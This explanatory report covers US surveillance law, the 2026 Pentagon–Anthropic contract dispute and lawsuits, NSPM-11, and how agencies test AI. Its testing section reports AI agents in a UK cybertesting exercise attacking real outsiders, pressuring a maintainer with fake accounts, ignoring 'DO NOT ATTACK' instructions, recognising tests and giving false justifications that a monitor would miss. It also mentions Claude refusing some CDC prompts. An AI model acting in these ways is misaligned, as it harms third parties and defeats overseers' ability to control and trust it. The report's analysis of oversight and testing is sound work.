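| The supplier's contract | The agency and the supplier, by agreement | The supplier, by suing or ending the deal |

In early 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over the company's terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance exception would have added limits only where the law does not already forbid such surveillance.

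### What surveillance law covers

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant from a judge. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies, and the Court ruled that they had needed a warrant because such records reveal so much about a person's life. But it called the decision narrow and said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

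Foreign intelligence has its own rules. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies without an order for each target, and the court instead approves the programme's procedures once a year. Most collection outside the country falls under Executive Order 12333, which involves no court.

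Messages that Americans send to a foreign target end up in the Section 702 database, which analysts can search for an American's name or email address. Congress tightened the rules for the FBI's searches in 2024, but a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that searches in that case had needed a warrant but still allowed the evidence. The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until 20 April 2026. Since then, the authority has depended on further action by Congress, although collection can continue for a while after a lapse because the surveillance court's existing approvals stay valid until they expire.

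These rules are awkward to apply to AI. The statute defines a query as the use of "terms" to retrieve stored communications, which fits an analyst typing a name into a search box. A model that reads the whole database for suspicious patterns might single out an American without anyone typing that person's name. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the limits on queries apply to that kind of search.

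The biggest gap is in data that the government buys. Many phone apps collect their users' locations for advertising, and data brokers sell this information. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but it does not cover most brokers. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. It had searched the American part of its location data five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. The NSA's director told Senator Ron Wyden in December 2023 that the agency bought records of internet traffic, some of it entirely within the United States. The rules for military intelligence count anything the public can buy as "publicly available". In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence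 told agencies to add safeguards for the most sensitive purchases, but a later director can withdraw that policy.

### Combining lawful data

Suppose an agency buys several months of phone location data with no names attached. One phone is at a house every night, at a shipyard on weekdays, at a mosque on Friday lunchtimes and at an addiction clinic one afternoon. Property records give the homeowner's name, a professional networking site confirms the job, and the locations of other phones show who else attends the mosque. The agency can now infer a named person's religion, health problems and associates. If it had demanded location records for the same months from the phone company for a criminal case, it would have needed a warrant under *Carpenter*.

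Removing names from phone records offers little protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

An analyst could do all this without AI, but only for a few people. If each profile took a day, a million profiles would take 4,000 analysts a working year. The need for so much labor used to protect most people, whatever the law allowed. A language model can read the posts, match the records and write the summaries with a tiny fraction of that labor. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) described how much data the Defense Department and other agencies collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it.

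Courts could decide that combining data is itself a search. A federal appeals court came close in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The police had photographed most of the city from aircraft, in images that showed each person as little more than a dot. The court found the programme unconstitutional, partly because officers could use other data to identify those people. But the case involved pictures the police had taken for themselves, in one city, for ordinary law enforcement, so the ruling might not stop an intelligence agency from analysing data it had bought.

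### Screening visa holders' speech

The government has already used such methods on political speech. In March 2025 State Department officials told the news site Axios that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups.

Academic associations sued over the wider policy of deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian activism. At the trial in July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had worked from a list of about 5,000 people and written reports on 100 to 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a private website that lists critics of Israel. In September 2025, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that officials had unconstitutionally targeted people for their speech, and that noncitizens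 lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. He later limited the remedy to the associations' members.

Young ruled on the deportation policy and its motives, and the testimony was mainly about people compiling reports by hand, so the case establishes little about how much the AI did or how accurate it was. It shows that officials can break the law by acting on information that anyone may lawfully read. But the ruling came more than six months after the first arrests. The people affected also knew about those arrests, whereas someone whom a model has added to a list without their knowledge has no arrest to challenge. Three labour unions challenged the monitoring itself in a separate lawsuit in October 2025.

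### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits that followed, sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

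In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions as a condition of putting Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. While the two sides were still exchanging drafts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's position a general rule in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, which required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

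Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company wanted the limit on weapons because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet. His reason for the limit on surveillance was partly legal, as he wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

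The dispute came to a head within about a week:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February Amodei refused in public, saying that the company could not agree "in good conscience".
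- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed formal findings that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, under two different laws. The department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

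According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied this label to an American company. The label also seemed inconsistent with the government's other actions. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal findings, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* noted that the military was still using Claude and had relied on it heavily in its campaign against Iran.

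### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI's published terms let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. They also named several existing laws and policies the department had to follow, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and the directive on autonomous weapons. Critics pointed out that a promise to obey existing law adds little to the law. In early March, OpenAI said the two sides had added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which also covered personal data bought from brokers. The NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement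 to use the models. OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of its safety software.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures in the original deal "safety theater". Yet the revised clause addressed the gap in the law on commercial data more directly than a general ban on "mass surveillance" would have. If OpenAI described the clause accurately, the department was willing to accept at least some limits beyond the law. But the word "intentional" leaves room for argument, and outsiders cannot check how the department interprets the clause in classified work.

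### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the two supply chain laws must be filed in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
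| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it beforehand | Giving it afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

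The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the courts also disagreed about the facts, particularly whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had it.

Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down after handing it over to the department. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which does not change by itself, and cannot see the department's prompts. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its main argument. Lin noted that this distrust appeared in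 the records only after the disagreement became public.

The majority in Washington reasoned that the department will want newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. The department, the judges wrote, cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In the California lawsuit, the government had relied on one such incident, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave it little weight, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

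The majority is right that a buyer depends on its supplier's future choices, but this is true of every AI company. It is a better reason to test each version and keep several suppliers than to single out Anthropic. The majority's answer to this objection was that Anthropic had openly said which uses it would not support. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

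As of late November 2026 neither case was over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

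For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, but it does not require any agency to buy Claude.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has comparable power over a company's chief executive. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "in our Republic" it is the president and the defence secretary who must balance the risks. In practice, someone also has to decide whether a particular search counts as "mass surveillance", a term with no settled legal meaning. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that the department phone the company in real time when it needed an exception.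 A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. The military would also find it hard to plan around a dozen suppliers with different policies. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

This is a strong argument for buying from another company, but a weaker one for the designation. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the government could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. The majority replied that Claude was also inside contractors' products, and that Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow review of each use. That might justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but it does not explain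 why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, as Hegseth's February announcement demanded.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law has not caught up with the technology. Wiretapping millions of Americans without court orders would be illegal, but buying their location records and having a model profile them might well be legal, and an "any lawful use" clause would then allow it. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was therefore only partly right when he said in February that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal" and that the department had no interest in it.

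But a supplier's contract is a poor way to close the gap, and only Congress can set a limit that binds every agency and supplier. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. It would probably never learn of a breach unless someone reported it. The limits might still have made a department lawyer or manager hesitate, but they would not have applied to any other company's model, and a future Anthropic chief executive could have given them up for a large enough contract.

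### The contract rules in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both lawsuits were pending. The memorandum does not name Anthropic or use the phrase "any lawful use", but Nguyen and Horowitz argue that its demands on suppliers can only be understood in the context of the dispute.

The central demand is in the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system on which missions depend:

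- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

Taken literally, the word "capability" requires more than a promise. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, whatever the contract says. An agency could remove that capability only by running its own copy on computers the supplier does not control. Based on Lin's findings, the military's version of Claude already met this standard. OpenAI's arrangement seems less consistent with it, since the company keeps control of safety software that could block a request. The reference to contractual clauses suggests the White House would accept a promise in such cases.

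The rule on modifications is useful for safety as well as control. If a supplier could quietly change a model after an agency had tested it, the test results would no longer be reliable. But a supplier that discovered a security flaw might have to wait for approval before fixing it, and the memorandum does not define a "material" change.

It is less clear whether the demand forbids contractual limits like Anthropic's. Breaking Defense describes the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, but the text is less direct. A clause against mass surveillance gives a supplier grounds for a legal complaint, but no power to stop the system from working. But the assurance pillar requires AI to operate in accordance with laws, government policies and guidance, and does not mention suppliers' policies. An agency could cite that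 omission to refuse such a clause, or could justify accepting one because nothing in the memorandum expressly forbids it. Defense Department officials have less choice, because Hegseth's January instruction covers every AI contract they sign.

The termination rule requires the officials in charge of national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's four pillars. The rule also applies to subcontractors. Officials can terminate a contract for convenience or for default. In a termination for convenience, the government alleges no fault and generally pays for the work done so far. In a termination for default, it says the company failed to perform, and the company may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement.

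The wording suggests that one refusal during negotiations would not be enough, but the memorandum does not define a pattern or say who decides. Besides access, the pillars include the ban on unlawful surveillance, so an official could in principle invoke the rule against a company that kept helping an agency to spy unlawfully. That seems unlikely, because the official would first have to accuse the agency of spying unlawfully.

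Agency heads may make exceptions of up to one year when they need a company for national security. The memorandum's examples include urgent operations, testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other critical missions. An exception is supposed to come with measures to reduce the risk and closer oversight. The agency head must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not say whether an agency can renew an exception after one year.

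Breaking Defense connects these exceptions to the NSA's use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos around April, weeks after the government labelled Anthropic a threat. An exception would let the agency keep the model without the administration withdrawing the label. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish the exceptions, so other suppliers may never learn which companies received one or what terms they had to accept.

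## Assessing and testing a system before it is used

Once officials classified a use as high-impact, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required the agency to write a risk and impact assessment and test the system before using it. M-25-21 has shorter versions of most of these steps. The passenger-scoring tool from the invented airport case shows what each step would involve.

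### Purpose, alternatives and failure modes

The agency first had to state the AI's purpose and expected benefit, supported by numbers or reasoned analysis. A goal such as "improve border security" would be useless to a reviewer because no test could show that the tool had failed to meet it. A better statement would commit the agency to finding at least 90% of the dangerous people on arriving flights while giving officers no more than 6,000 wrong names per million passengers.

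The assessment also had to show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives. For the border agency, these might include its existing name-matching program, more analysts, or a better rule for transliterating foreign names. The most convincing evidence would be a trial of each option on the same past cases. A supplier's comparison of its product with other AI products does not show that the agency needs AI.

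The assessment next covered the ways the system could fail. The Framework noted that a system can also cause harm when it works properly, for example if staff use it in a setting it was not built for. The border agency's list should therefore include an officer treating a score as a finding, as well as the false match that produced the score. A reviewer should expect the agency to estimate how likely each failure is and to say who it would harm and how staff would notice it. The agency is not ready to rely on the tool if nobody can say how staff would notice a failure.

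### Five questions about the data

Agencies had to check that the data behind a system were good enough for its purpose. An agency that could not see the data had to get an adequate description from the supplier. The Framework required answers to five questions, though only "to the extent practicable":

1. **Where did the data for a purchased model come from, and how good are they?** A reviewer should look for a written account of the sources, dates and known gaps, and a sample that agency staff have checked themselves.
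2. **How are the data relevant to the task?** The agency could show that the tool performs worse without each source. Travel histories are easy to collect, but that does not mean they help to identify terrorists.
3. **Do they cover the range of inputs the system will meet?** For passengers, this means comparing the data with actual arrivals by alphabet, route and type of document.
4. **Is the source reliable?** A fingerprint record deserves more trust than a name from a paid informant, and the file should distinguish them.
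5. **How will the agency measure the AI's errors and keep them within reasonable limits?** A good answer gives a maximum error rate and explains how staff will find out whether a flag was right.

The fifth question is especially hard in security work. If officers refuse entry to a harmless traveller, the agency may never learn of its mistake. It may even record the refusal as a success, and a model trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake. With commercial language models, the first three questions are also hard, because suppliers often disclose little about their training data. The agency has to rely more on its own tests.

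### Realistic tests and independent evaluation

The agency had to test the system in a realistic context and show that it worked as intended, delivered its benefits and kept the risks under control. The Framework encouraged pilots and limited releases for the last stages of testing.

The border agency could run the tool on real arrivals for several months while hiding the scores from officers. It could then compare the scores with what it later learned about the passengers, without anyone being detained because of the trial. The agency would still need a second trial in which officers use the scores, since their mistakes also affect the outcome. Reviewers should ask whether the test included bad scans, misspelt names and cases that the developers had never seen. They should also see the failed runs, which are easy to leave out of a summary.

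The independent evaluation had to cover the system's specific purpose and planned deployment, so a general product certificate was not enough. The evaluator could not be directly involved in developing the system. But the Chief AI Officer could act as the evaluator, despite also having a duty under the Framework to remove barriers to AI use. The officer also either chaired the board that received the evaluation or chose its chair. A sceptical reviewer would want an evaluator who chose the test cases, had access to the raw results and did not answer to anyone who wanted the system approved.

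Finally, the agency had to drop the system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". "Unmitigated risks" is ambiguous, but it most sensibly means the risks that remain after the agency has added its safeguards. Officials had no scale for comparing the benefit of catching a smuggler with the harm of wrongly detaining an engineer, so they had to use judgment. A few calculations can still clarify what they are weighing.

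### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are threats. Its tool flags 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 95 of the 100 threats and about 5,000 harmless people, so only about 2% of the people it flags are threats.

The general formula is:

**Share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ [(p × d) + ((1 − p) × f)]**

Here *p* is the proportion of threats in the group, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. In this case, the formula gives:

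(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.9999 × 0.005)] ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The result is so low because threats are rare, and even detecting every threat would barely raise it. For half the flags to be right, the agency would have to cut false alarms from one in 200 harmless people to about one in 10,500.

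Headline figures can hide this problem. The supplier could truthfully call the tool 99.5% accurate, because it classifies that share of passengers correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate. Laboratory tests can also mislead. If the developers tested the tool on 1,000 known threats and 1,000 harmless people, it would correctly flag 950 of the threats and wrongly flag five of the harmless people, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. At an airport, about 98% of the same tool's flags would be wrong.

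The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that a person is a threat from one in 10,000 to about one in 54. What officials may reasonably do with it depends on how much harm they would cause to the roughly 53 people wrongly flagged for each real threat.

| Action based on a flag alone | Reasonable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst checks the person's records | Yes | The check costs a harmless traveller little |
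| An officer asks a few extra questions | Usually | The delay is short, if the officer knows that most flags are wrong |
| Officials detain the person overnight or refuse entry | No | They would do this to about 5,000 harmless people to stop 95 threats |
| The agency adds the person to a watchlist | No | The mistake could spread to other agencies and last for years |

More serious action needs separate evidence. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 threats and only 25 of the 5,000 harmless people. About 78% of the remaining flags would then be correct. But a second database containing the same badly transliterated name would probably repeat the first mistake, so checking it would not help the engineer.

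The same arithmetic can be used to compare alternatives. Suppose the agency's old name-matching program catches 80 of the 100 threats and produces 2,000 false alarms. The AI catches 15 more threats but produces 3,000 more false alarms, or 200 for each extra threat. That may be well worth it if a false alarm takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, but terrible if it puts someone in detention for a night. A reviewer should therefore approve the tool only for specified actions.

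All of this assumes the agency knows its error rates. Real terrorists are rare, so test sets often contain few of them. A tool that catches 19 of 20 known cases has a measured detection rate of 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to nearly 100%.

### Why general-purpose models and agents are harder to test

The passenger tool does one job, and its answers are either right or wrong. A language model can do many jobs, so it has no single error rate, and its answers to the same question may vary. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) notes that testing such systems exhaustively is not feasible. The practical response is to test a model for a few defined jobs and allow it to do only those.

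Agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, are even harder to test. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. Testers who check steps one by one could miss how often the whole task fails.

The conditions of use also change after the test. Targets learn to avoid suspicious words, a crisis brings in messages unlike those in the test, and suppliers release new versions of their models every few months. A study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much can change between versions and how hard it is to interpret a good result.

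AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026 the institute was testing models' hacking skills, with open internet access and some safety filters off, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 by its model Mythos 5. In the worst, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's October summary of its follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

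*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), gives the full results. The researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before the attack, this time in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

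Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. An agency therefore has to test an agent by giving it the task and watching what it does, rather than by asking it what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. For either company's models, an approval based on one version would have been a poor guide to how the next would behave.

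Anthropic's models may appear to have improved partly because the newer ones can recognise the test. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a behavioural test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the models becoming safer and how much from their becoming better at recognising this kind of test.

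A model that recognises a simulation can also behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its software tools were returning fake results. It might have been more careful if it had believed the setting was real, so its 32% figure could overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had described its real victims as simulated too.

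When a system never misbehaves in a test, the reason still matters. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might be more likely to try where attacking is easier.

The study covered only hacking exercises, with the models' safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so its percentages do not predict how a model would behave when summarising intelligence. They are more relevant to an agency that wants to use AI agents for cyber operations. Such an agency should make its tests as close to real work as it safely can, and compare the results with closely monitored live use. It should also isolate the test environment, because AISI's test reached people outside it.

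### Monitoring and retesting

The Framework required agencies to keep monitoring and testing a high-impact system after deployment, and to give the results to its operators. People also had to review the system periodically to check whether its risks or the agency's needs had changed. But the Framework set no intervals and did not specify which changes should lead to a new test.

The Pentagon's buying rules have a similar gap. Lugo and Davis traced two hypothetical projects, one AI and one ordinary software, through the planning stage of the department's software acquisition process. The core guidance was adequate for breaking work into parts and for general cybersecurity, but it offered weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but project staff would have to find them and decide how to apply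 them.

An agency could reasonably require a retest after any of these events:

- The supplier or the agency changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its safety filters.
- The system gains or loses an important source of data.
- The agency uses it for a new purpose or on a different group of people.
- Officials begin to take more serious action on its output.
- The number of flags or confirmed errors goes outside limits set in advance.
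- Someone reports a serious incident, or adversaries appear to have learned how to evade the system.

Screening a different group can change how often the tool's flags are correct, even when the software stays the same. If the agency extended its screening to 10 million people and the number of threats remained at 100, the tool would produce about 50,000 false flags, and the share of flags that were correct would fall from 1.9% to 0.2%.

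Missed threats are harder to monitor than false alarms. Officers can investigate the people the tool flags, but the five threats it missed are among nearly 995,000 people whom nobody examined. An audit of 1,000 of those people would have about a one in 200 chance of finding any of the missed threats. A better method is to insert invented records of threats and count how many the tool flags, though this works only if the records are realistic.

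With agents, staff need to monitor actions as well as written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point to another incident involving Mythos 5, in one of Anthropic's tests. The company's monitor, which checked the model's work afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning contained a false justification for it. Records of new accounts, outgoing data and changed files are harder to explain away.

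### Independent testing in the military

The American military has had an independent tester for its weapons since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In operational testing, troops use a weapon in conditions close to combat. Congress acted after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The testing office reports to the defence secretary and Congress, so it is far more independent than a Chief AI Officer who evaluates the agency's own system.

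The office is now much smaller. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025, but the office had lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It gained new units for cyber and space.

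The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its review of the cuts, *Weapon Systems Testing*, on 30 June 2026. It found that in February the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for getting new weapons to troops. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. Test staff told GAO they worried that the military services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires on other routes. The staff had also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

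The figure of 15 covers weapons of every kind, and GAO did not count how many of them use AI. The fast track is outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of it. The office's full list also fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults but did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

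Hegseth has defended taking more risk in acquisition in order to "decrease operational risk", meaning the danger to troops who wait too long for new equipment. The argument works best for cheap equipment with obvious faults. Operators will notice a drone that keeps crashing, and the manufacturer can fix it. But if target-recognition software mistakes tractors for missile launchers in certain light, they may not find out until after a strike. Independent testers are most valuable for hidden faults like this, and the office has lost many of the people who might find them.

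Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 it removed links to 25 years of annual reports. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has republished the files. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving the department's test policies, and the department fully agreed with seven. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the department had not acted on any by August.

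### NSPM-11's four properties

The White House did not set a pass mark for any of the four properties that NSPM-11 requires of AI. The table lists ways an agency might test each one.

| Property | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Reliability (performing as required) | Repeat the same cases and check that detection and false alarms stay within set limits |
| Robustness (coping with changed conditions) | Try misspelt names, poor images, new routes and deliberate attempts at evasion |
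| Steerability (pursuing the objectives people set) | Give an agent a long task with a tempting shortcut that its instructions forbid |
| Controllability (allowing people to monitor and correct it) | Hold an unannounced drill to see how fast staff can stop it and undo its actions |

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. Mythos 5 was capable enough to pursue a complicated, multi-step attack, but an explicit instruction did not always stop it, which is a failure of steerability. Steerability matters much less for the passenger tool, which only produces scores.

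The list omits whether the AI is worth using at all, a question central to the 2024 assessment. A tool could be reliable in NSPM-11's sense even if it were wrong about 98% of the people it flags, provided its specification allowed a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The memorandum does not direct agencies to compare AI with other methods or to weigh its benefits against its risks, though the missing governance policy might.

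The White House asked the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the head of the NSA, to write the standard testing methods. The methods must cover how to verify that a system meets requirements and how to maintain high-security systems over time. Common methods would let agencies reuse each other's results, and suppliers would not have to take a different test for every customer. But developers may start to build models to pass a fixed test, and models may learn to recognise it, so the methods will need new test cases that are kept secret.

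NSPM-11 also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Agencies could use it to try out agents on copies of real networks without endangering outsiders. GAO's *Testing and Evaluation Guide*, a draft published in September 2026, is a possible starting point for testing ordinary commercial products. The NSA, which has a role in writing the standard methods, has staff with the technical skill and clearances for the work. But the agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos itself, so it would be helping to set the tests for a product it already wants to use.

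## Checking for bias and discrimination

A system can meet its overall accuracy target and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. In the invented airport case, a tool that handles transliterated names badly could still have a low average error rate, because most passengers' names cause no difficulty. The agency would find the fault only by comparing error rates between groups.

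The tool may also miss real threats by failing to connect a dangerous person from the same group with their own record.

### How bias gets into a system

Training data often under-represent some groups. A face recognition algorithm learns from large collections of photos, and if few of them show West African women, it may rate their faces as more alike than they are. *FRTE Demographics*, a results page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists under-representation in training photos as one cause of false matches. These occur even when the photos being compared are excellent. Bad photography tends to cause the opposite error, in which the system fails to match two photos of the same person. A camera may underexpose dark skin or catch a very tall person at an odd angle. A better camera would reduce these missed matches but would do little about false ones.

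Labels can reflect past suspicion instead of past wrongdoing. Suppose 100,000 people arrive on each of two air routes, and 1% of the passengers on both are smuggling something. If officers searched 10% of the passengers on the first route and 1% on the second, they would have caught about 100 smugglers on the first and 10 on the second. A model trained on those records would rate the first route as ten times as dangerous, and officers who relied on those ratings would keep searching that route more and catching more smugglers there, which would seem to confirm the ratings.

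If an agency deletes ethnicity and religion from its data but keeps birthplace, language, surname and phone location, a model can still largely infer them. Deleting them also makes any bias harder to find, because the agency can no longer compare results between groups.

Finally, an agency may use a system on people it was not built for. Developers often recommend settings based on their own trials, and the people in those trials may be very different from those at a checkpoint abroad. A language model that rates threats well in English may do worse with Pashto slang.

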